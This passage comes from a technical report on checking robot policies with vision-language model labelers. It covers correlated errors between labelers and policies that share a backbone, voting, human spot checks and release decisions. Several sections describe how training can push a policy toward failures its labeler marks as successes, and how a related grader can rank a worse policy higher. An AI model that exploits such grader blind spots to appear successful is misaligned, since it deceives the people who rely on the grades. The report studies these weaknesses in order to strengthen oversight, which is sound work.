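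Navasardyan and colleagues tested cropping in two steps. A model first used four frames and the instruction to draw a rectangle around the region needed to judge the outcome. The labeler then judged the recording cropped to that rectangle. With Gemini 3 Flash in both steps, average balanced accuracy rose by 2.3 points, from 0.773 to 0.797. The gain was 10.7 points on SimplerEnv, where the workspace is wide and the object small, but balanced accuracy on contact-rich assembly reached only 0.591.

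In a related test with Gemma-4-31B as the labeler, blacking out the surroundings scored 0.784 and cropping scored 0.787, so much of the benefit of cropping seems to come from removing distractions. Cropping may not help if the encoder can't represent the gap beside a cup.

Cropping could be more useful as a second opinion. Of Gemini's 2,166 verdicts, it corrected 223 and made 160 correct ones wrong. Gemini was wrong on about a quarter of the full recordings, so comparing its verdicts on the full and cropped versions would have exposed roughly four in ten of its errors, while also flagging those 160 correct verdicts. This costs little and needs no second model family. Nobody has checked whether the exposed errors are the ones that a related policy shares.

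### Other families and other pretraining

In the language and image studies described earlier, models from other families generally made better checkers. The robot evidence shows the same pattern, but the difference is small. Based on the error correlations calculated earlier from FailBench, choosing a labeler from a different family would remove less than half of the correlation.

The case for also changing the pretraining comes from research on image classifiers. Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk reported in 2021 that the more two models' training methods differed, the less correlated their errors were. By combining two models that were each about 76.5% accurate on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, they reached 83.4%. Combining a strong model with a much less accurate one could also improve on the strong model alone.

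Later results give less reason to expect this from two modern VLMs. Kim and colleagues found that accurate language models tend to make the same mistakes even when they come from different developers. The models in the 2021 study also differed in what they were trained to do, for example assigning photographs to categories or matching them with captions. Swapping one VLM for another may change little besides the developer, and fine-tuning both on the same robot recordings could make their errors more similar. Switching to a touch model trained from scratch, like that of Wu and colleagues, is a much larger change.

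### Policies built on video-generation models

A team can also change the policy, for example to a world-action model. These policies are built on networks pretrained to generate video, so they have learned to predict how a scene will change. *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys the growing number of ways to turn such predictions into robot actions. Such a policy might detect that a cup hasn't risen with the gripper, because the next image doesn't match its prediction.

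Some evidence suggests that these policies fail on different tasks from VLAs. *Dynin-Robotics* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared the VLM-based π0.5 with the video-based Mimic-Video on two simulated tasks. π0.5 was better at selecting the right fruit, while Mimic-Video was competitive at inserting a flower, particularly when the instructions were indirect. Replacing the instruction with random characters also reduced π0.5's success more than Mimic-Video's. But the comparison covers only two tasks, and different success rates don't show which individual failures a VLM labeler would miss.

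Both kinds of policy often fail at contact-rich tasks when they have only cameras. Across five such tasks in *TacPAC* (2026), a video-based policy succeeded in 28% of attempts and π0.5 in 36%, compared with 64% for the paper's own policy, which uses touch. A camera-based labeler may misjudge the same contacts, whichever kind of network controls the robot.

A video-based policy can also contain a VLM. *UniWAM* (2026) combines a VLM, a video generator and an action predictor in one policy, and its developers used a VLM to annotate some of the human videos in its training data. No study appears to have measured error correlation between a video-based policy and a VLM labeler, so this pairing is only a promising candidate for now.

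### What a vote can correct

Navasardyan and colleagues also took a majority vote of FailBench's three best labelers. The vote scored 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the best labeler alone. On contact-rich assembly, the vote scored 0.55, below the 0.60 that Gemini 3 Flash scored in the main test.

The overall gain from voting was small largely because the labelers' errors were correlated. Given the false-accept and false-reject rates estimated earlier, a vote of three labelers with independent errors would have scored about 0.82. All three were wrong on 134 attempts, compared with about 40 expected if their errors were independent. The vote corrected mistakes that only one labeler made, but it could not help when misleading evidence caused most of them to be wrong.

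A stricter rule might suit a team that filters training data. If all three labelers had to accept an episode, at most 134 of the 1,176 failures (11%) would get through. But Gemma-4-31B alone rejects about a third of real successes, so the filter would discard at least that share.

The researchers judged the gain marginal because a vote roughly triples the cost, but labeling can be inexpensive. Chen estimates that 1,000 verdicts from the open labeler RoboJev cost $0.19 in computing time, excluding video processing and the cost of running the service. Three such verdicts would usually cost far less than the robot time used to record the episode. The choice of labelers matters more than the cost, because two labelers related to the policy can outvote a third that has detected the policy's failure.

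Giving more weight to confident labelers is also risky on a new robot. On average, RoboJev's stated probabilities differed from its actual success rates by about 3 percentage points on a familiar type of arm and 15 points on unfamiliar setups.

### Trading accuracy for independence

An unrelated labeler may be less accurate than a related one. Suppose that the policy is wrong about 10% of grasps. If the labeler's error rate is p and its error correlation with the policy is r, the earlier formula becomes

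both wrong = 0.1p + 0.3r√(p(1 − p))

disagreement = 0.1 + p − 2 × (both wrong).

The table applies these formulas to 1,000 grasps. The sensor's error rate is hypothetical.

| Labeler | Both wrong | Disagreements | Wrong labels in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related, 10% errors, r = 0.5 | 55 | 90 | 100 |
| Unrelated, 20% errors, r = 0 | 20 | 260 | 200 |
| Unrelated, 20% errors, r = 0.2 | 44 | 212 | 200 |
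| Sensor, 5% errors, r = 0 | 5 | 140 | 50 |
| Coin toss | 50 | 500 | 500 |

Labeling by coin toss leaves fewer undetected errors than using a labeler that shares the policy's foundation model, so a team can't choose a labeler by the number of undetected errors alone. The right choice also depends on how the team handles cases where the labeler and the policy disagree.

If a person or an instrument can resolve every disagreement between the labeler and the policy, the fully independent labeler leaves 20 errors (2%), compared with 55 (5.5%) for the related one. This takes 170 more checks, about five for each shared error removed. The independent labeler is the better choice if keeping one shared error out of the training data is worth five more checks, as it may be when the error could damage equipment or become more common through training.

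If the team discards the disagreements, the related labeler leaves 910 grasps, 6.0% of them mislabeled, and the unrelated one leaves 740, 2.7% of them mislabeled. This favors the unrelated labeler when data is plentiful. But discarding the disagreements also removes the policy errors that the labeler caught, which are useful to any method that learns from failures.

If the team accepts every label, the related labeler produces half as many wrong labels as the unrelated one. However, it confirms 55% of the policy's errors, compared with 20% for the unrelated one, and errors that the labels confirm are harder to correct through training. The team would need a training experiment to tell which labeler is better in this case.

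All these comparisons assume r = 0, which favors the unrelated labeler. Its advantage in undetected errors disappears once r reaches about 0.29, just above the highest correlation between unrelated labelers in FailBench. At r = 0.2, removing one shared error takes about 11 additional checks instead of five. The FailBench correlations are between pairs of labelers, and the correlation between a labeler and a policy could be higher or lower.

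### When to keep the related labeler

A related labeler can be the better choice if it is much more accurate. Suppose the related labeler is wrong on 5% of grasps and its errors correlate with the policy's at r = 0.5, while an unrelated labeler is wrong on 30% with r = 0.2. Per 1,000 grasps, the related labeler leaves 38 undetected errors and 75 disagreements, while the unrelated one leaves about 57 and 285. The related labeler is better on both counts. A weak unrelated labeler could also remove much of the benefit of practice, as the weaker reward models did in the PaLI comparison.

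A team can often keep the accurate labeler and add a narrow check for the failure it misses. For example, if the labeler counts a grasp as successful when the gripper closes beside a cup, the team can check the gripper's opening to catch that error and still use the labeler to judge which object went where.

Before choosing, the team should run both labelers on the policy's unnoticed failures, and on enough successes to detect a labeler that rejects almost everything. If the related labeler accepts fewer of those failures and a similar share of successes, the team has little reason to replace it.

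| Situation | Choice |
|---|---|
| The outcome depends on contact that cameras don't show | Force, touch or joint signals, with a camera-based labeler for the object's identity and location |
| The robot repeats one task at a fixed station | An instrumented fixture, a scale or a pressure sensor |
| The outcome is visible but occupies a small part of the image | A crop, compared with the verdict on the full image |
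| The main camera can't see the outcome but another could | Another camera, with a separate question about each view |
| Two labelers are about equally accurate on the policy's own attempts | The one with the lower measured error correlation, or the unrelated one if there is no measurement |
| The unrelated labeler is somewhat less accurate, and the team can resolve disagreements | The unrelated labeler, if a shared error costs more than the additional checks |
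| The related labeler is much more accurate | The related labeler, plus an independent check for the failures it misses |
| Several labelers are similarly accurate and their errors overlap little | A majority vote, or unanimous acceptance if false accepts are especially harmful |
| The policy is built on a video-generation model | The same tests as for a VLA, because its independence from VLM labelers is unmeasured |

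## Deciding what to check by hand and when to trust the policy

People can check only some of a robot's episodes by hand. Reviewing the episodes on which the labeler and the policy disagree, and trusting the rest, is sound only if agreement is good evidence of correctness. A shared backbone can make it weaker evidence.

### When agreement limits error

In co-training, two models learn from different parts of the same example and supply labels for each other. To decide whether a name refers to a person or a place, one model might use the name itself and the other the words around it. Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester proved in *PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training* that, under certain conditions, how often two such models disagree limits how often either can be wrong, and that this limit can be calculated without knowing the correct answers.

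Suppose that after each grasp the labeler and the policy each treat the object as either held or missed. Let d be the share of the labeler's "missed" verdicts on which the policy acts as if the object were held. With plenty of data, and if the models agree on more than half the cases for each verdict,

policy's error rate on real misses ≤ d / (1 − 2d).

If d is 5%, the policy is wrong on at most 5.6% of real misses. The same reasoning limits its error rate on real grasps, and swapping the two models gives the limits for the labeler. Two models that were always wrong would also agree perfectly, but a few cases with known outcomes are enough to rule this out.

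The proof assumes that the two models' inputs are independent given the true answer. If so, then among real misses, the labeler's verdict doesn't help predict the policy's. Any correlation between the verdicts must come from the true answer, so two models that agree extensively must both be tracking it.

This step fails when the two models share a backbone, because they can make the same mistakes. Suppose a robot makes 1,000 grasps, of which 800 succeed and 100 obviously miss. In the other 100, the jaws look lined up with the object in the main camera's view but close beside it. If both models judge grasps by that alignment, both count 900 as successes and 100 as misses. They never disagree, so the formula gives an error rate of zero, even though each model is wrong about 100 of the 200 real misses.

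The limit can hold even when errors are somewhat correlated. Suppose held and missed grasps are equally common and each model is wrong on 10% of both. At an error correlation of r = 0.5, the models disagree on 9% of grasps and the formula gives 11%, which is above the true error rate of 10%. At r = 0.8, they disagree on 3.6% and the formula gives 3.9%, which is far too low.

Using unrelated models does not guarantee independence either, because both may fail on the same transparent cup. Dasgupta and colleagues acknowledge that their independence assumption is at best approximately true in practice. A camera image and a force reading are closer to independent than the outputs of two networks given the same image.

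### Disagreement as a warning sign

Disagreement can still be a useful warning when it occurs. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, had one language model answer a question and used a second model to compute how improbable the answer's words were. This takes a single pass through the second model.

Gorbett and Jana scored this signal by the chance that it rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing would score 0.5. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the signal's average score was 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. The signal rose sharply when only the first model was wrong, but not when the second shared its error. When Qwen2.5-7B checked Mistral-7B's answers to trivia questions, the score fell to 0.42, worse than guessing. They attribute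 such failures to the two models having similar gaps in knowledge or nearly equal accuracy.

A related checker was sometimes better than an unrelated one. Llama-3-8B checked a smaller Llama model's answers better than Qwen2.5-7B did, scoring 0.82 against 0.79 on MMLU and 0.94 against 0.74 on trivia questions without supporting text. These were all language tasks. A robot policy produces no text to score this way, so a robot team would have to compare verdicts instead.

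### Checking episodes on which both agree

A reviewer who checks only the episodes where the labeler and the policy disagree will miss every error they share. The table applies the earlier joint-error formula to 1,000 episodes, with the labeler and the policy each wrong on 10%.

| | Independent errors | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes on which they agree | 820 | 910 |
| Agreed episodes on which both are wrong | 10 | 55 |
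| Errors expected in 200 random agreed episodes | About 2 | About 12 |
| Labeler errors among the disagreements | 90 | 45 |

Reviewing only the disagreements would make the labeler with correlated errors look better than the other one. The team would find 45 of its errors, compared with 90 of the other labeler's, and might conclude that it makes half as many errors, although both make 100.

A random check of 200 agreed episodes is a good way to distinguish independent errors from errors correlated at r = 0.5. The reviewer will find seven or more shared errors about 1% of the time if the errors are independent, and about 96% of the time if r = 0.5. If the reviewer finds none, the error rate among agreed episodes is probably below 1.5%.

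A high count doesn't prove that the errors are correlated. Two models with independent error rates of 20% would also produce about 12 errors in 200 agreed episodes, but they would disagree on 32% of all episodes instead of 9%. So the team also needs to record the disagreement rate.

Random checks can be quick when the outcome is easy to see. *AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a person can review recordings of 50 simple tabletop attempts in one or two minutes, so 200 would take less than ten. The reviewer shouldn't see either model's verdict, and including some episodes where the models disagreed keeps the reviewer from assuming that they agreed on all of them. If the recording doesn't show the outcome, the reviewer should mark the episode "unclear" and the team should establish the outcome another way, because a person who guesses from the same camera view may repeat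 the models' mistake.

### Directing further checks

Once a random sample has given the overall error rate, extra checks should go where shared errors are most likely. Suppose 60 of 1,000 agreed episodes are wrong, and 40 of those are among 150 episodes involving contact, a hidden object or a near miss. Checking 200 episodes at random would find about 12 errors. Checking 100 at random and 100 from the difficult group would find about 33, but only the 100 random checks in the second plan would give a direct estimate of the overall error rate.

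Episodes whose outcomes depend on contact are good ones to check by hand first, because Navasardyan and colleagues found labelers weakest on them. The errors they reviewed included jaws closing on nothing, slipping grasps and objects released in the wrong place. In one case, the labeler counted a bolt as inserted when the robot had only carried it to the hole and turned it halfway.

Counting near misses as successes can greatly inflate a policy's success rate. *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested policies on closing a laptop. MolmoAct2 nearly closed the lid in 24 of 25 attempts but finished the task in only seven. A labeler that counted "nearly closed" as "closed" would have reported 96% success instead of 28%.

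The labeler itself is a poor tool for finding these episodes, since a near miss that it misreads looks to it like a clear success. A team can select them from other records:

- For contact, choose tasks such as insertion and fastening, and grasps with an unusual gripper opening or force.
- For hidden outcomes, choose episodes in which the arm blocked the main camera at the moment that decided the result.
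- For near misses, choose episodes that ended close to the limit that defines success, using a measurement or a camera that neither model uses.

### Why confidence is a poor guide

Checking only the episodes on which a model is uncertain would miss its confident errors. On MMLU, OLMo-7B's uncertainty separated its right and wrong answers no better than guessing (a score of 0.50). Using Qwen2.5-7B's reaction to the same answers instead raised the score to 0.90. Uncertainty was more useful on trivia questions, where Llama-3-8B's scored 0.86, so the usefulness of uncertainty has to be measured for each task.

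Asking for a direct verdict did not solve the problem. When Gorbett and Jana asked the second model whether the answer was correct and used its probability for "yes", the average score was between 0.51 and 0.53 on three tests and 0.60 on the fourth. Many robot labelers produce confidence in much the same way, although stronger models may do better.

A policy can also be consistently wrong. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) uses one detector for erratic behavior and another for failure to make progress on the task. A policy that smoothly moves an empty gripper to the box may not trigger the detector for erratic behavior. The progress detector uses a VLM, so a team would have to check whether that VLM shares the policy's errors. Other monitors use a policy's internal features to detect signs of failure, but Navasardyan and colleagues note that these monitors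 lose accuracy with clutter, new objects or changed lighting.

Low confidence is therefore a good reason to check an episode, but high confidence is not a good reason to skip one.

### Who should grade the final test

The labeler used to train a policy should not also be used to judge whether the policy is ready for use. Training can make the policy more likely to fail in ways the labeler marks as success, even if the two models have different backbones. A model closely related to either one may make the same labeling errors.

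A grader that shares a foundation model with the policy can make a worse policy look better. In the hypothetical comparison below, both graders accept every real success. The related grader accepts 60% of unnoticed failures and no visible ones, while the independent grader accepts 10% of each kind.

| Per 100 attempts | Current policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 75 | 70 |
| Unnoticed failures | 5 | 25 |
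| Visible failures | 20 | 5 |
| Successes according to the related grader | 78 | 85 |
| Successes according to the independent grader | 77.5 | 73 |

The related grader scores the new policy seven points higher than the old one, but the new policy actually succeeds five points less often and produces five times as many unnoticed failures. The independent grader also makes mistakes, but it ranks the policies correctly.

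### Blind comparison by people

People can grade a policy without relying on any model related to it. In *RoboArena*, Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) organized such a test at seven universities and research institutions. An evaluator chose a task, arranged the scene and ran two policies one after the other from closely matched starting conditions, without knowing which policies they were. The evaluator then gave each a progress score from 0 to 100, picked the better one and explained why.

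This protocol is valuable because all seven policies came from the PaliGemma or π0 base models, so a labeler from the same family could have shared errors with every policy. The researchers used language models and VLMs to sort tasks and summarize comments, but people supplied the scores.

After 612 comparisons, RoboArena's ranking of seven policies matched a reference ranking better than a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks did. To produce the reference ranking, evaluators scored all seven policies on the tasks from those comparisons, for a total of 4,284 attempts. Because RoboArena and the reference used the same tasks, the result is somewhat biased in RoboArena's favor.

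A ranking also can't show whether the best policy is good enough. Nguyen and colleagues ran 5,699 blind comparisons at 124 sites with four kinds of robot. MolmoAct2 had the highest estimated relative score of the five VLAs in all six task categories, but its success rates were only 6% to 13%, and no other system exceeded 13% in any category. A release test therefore needs a success rate measured against written criteria as well as a comparison with the current policy.

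It also has to use the exact version that the team plans to release. In the same project, the rankings of general-purpose policies before fine-tuning were poor predictors of their rankings afterward. Even on one robot arm, the fine-tuned LingBot-VLA v2 opened a drawer in all 25 attempts but never put a marker in its holder. An average over other tasks would be of little use in predicting either result.

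### An automatic test with a related grader

AutoEval replaces the human evaluator with a trained success classifier and uses a separate policy to reset the scene. In one 24-hour run, a robot completed about 850 attempts and needed human help three times. Across five tasks and six policies, the average correlation between automatic and human success rates was 0.94.

The classifier is a fine-tuned version of PaliGemma. One of the six policies, Open π0, reproduces π0, which uses PaliGemma as its backbone, so the classifier and this policy are separate fine-tunes of the same base model. The table gives each policy's successes in 250 attempts.

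| Policy | AutoEval | Human evaluation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open π0 | 141 | 126 | +15 |
| Octo | 10 | 2 | +8 |
| SuSIE | 28 | 25 | +3 |
| OpenVLA | 100 | 99 | +1 |
| MiniVLA | 128 | 127 | +1 |
| SuSIE-LL | 1 | 0 | +1 |

AutoEval overcounted successes most for Open π0, the policy with the clearest link to the grader. Nine of the 15 extra successes came from folding a cloth, where AutoEval counted 12 successes and people counted three. People scored Open π0 and MiniVLA almost equally, but AutoEval put Open π0 13 successes ahead. A high overall correlation can therefore hide an error large enough to affect a choice between two policies.

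This is only weak evidence of a family effect. The automatic and human results may come from separate attempts, so some of the difference could be chance. Octo also received eight extra successes, although its backbone is not PaliGemma. The two may also have applied different standards. People counted a cloth as folded if it was at least a quarter of the way across, while the classifier had to choose between "folded" and "unfolded". To settle the question, people and several unrelated classifiers would have to grade the same recordings.

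Zhou and colleagues also took precautions that many teams could copy. They trained the classifier on about 1,000 hand-labeled images per scene and used it only if its accuracy exceeded 95%. However, they measured accuracy on about 100 held-out images and on recordings of a person driving the arm, which may not resemble a policy's own failures. In 50 attempts by Open π0 to put a toy eggplant in a sink, AutoEval wrongly counted three failures as successes.

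| Method | Best use in a release test | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Blind human comparison | Varied tasks, and choosing between two policies | Takes time; doesn't show whether either policy is good enough |
| Instrumented task | Repeated tasks with a measurable outcome, such as an electrical connection | Covers only what the instrument measures |
| Automatic visual grading | Large numbers of attempts between human tests | May share errors with the policy |

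Automatic grading and human checks work well together. An automatic grader can run on hundreds of attempts while people check a random sample of its verdicts for each policy. If the checks show that the grader overrates one policy, the team can correct that policy's measured success rate or have people grade all its attempts.

### The release decision

A reviewer should ask for the following evidence, in this order:

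1. Who or what decided that each test attempt had succeeded, and what that grader shares with the policy and its training labeler.
2. Results for the exact policy, robot, cameras and tasks that the team plans to use.
3. The number of attempts at each task. Navasardyan and colleagues note that teams typically compare policies on 20 to 30 real attempts. With 20 successes in 25 attempts, the 95% interval runs from about 61% to 91%. With 160 in 200, it narrows to about 74% to 85%.
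4. Separate counts of noticed and unnoticed failures, for both the new policy and the current one.
5. The results of a blind check of random agreed episodes and of the extra checks on difficult cases.

Errors in the training labels and errors by the policy require different decisions. A policy can pass an independent test even if the labeler made many mistakes. The team can then release the policy but should correct the labels before training again.

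| Finding | Decision |
|---|---|
| Only the training labeler, or a close relative of it or the policy, graded the test | Stop until a person or an instrument has determined the outcomes |
| The whole interval for the true success rate is below the requirement | Stop |
| The policy carries on after a failure that could injure someone or damage equipment | Stop, even if the average success rate has risen |
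| Unnoticed failures are more common than with the current policy | Stop, unless another system reliably catches them before they do harm |
| The interval for the success rate includes the requirement | Run more attempts |
| Human and automatic results differ on one task | Have people grade more attempts at that task |
| The grader's origin is unknown | Have people check a random sample of its verdicts, including agreed successes |
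| The policy passed an independent test, but many agreed training labels are wrong | Release is possible; check and correct the labels before the next round of training |
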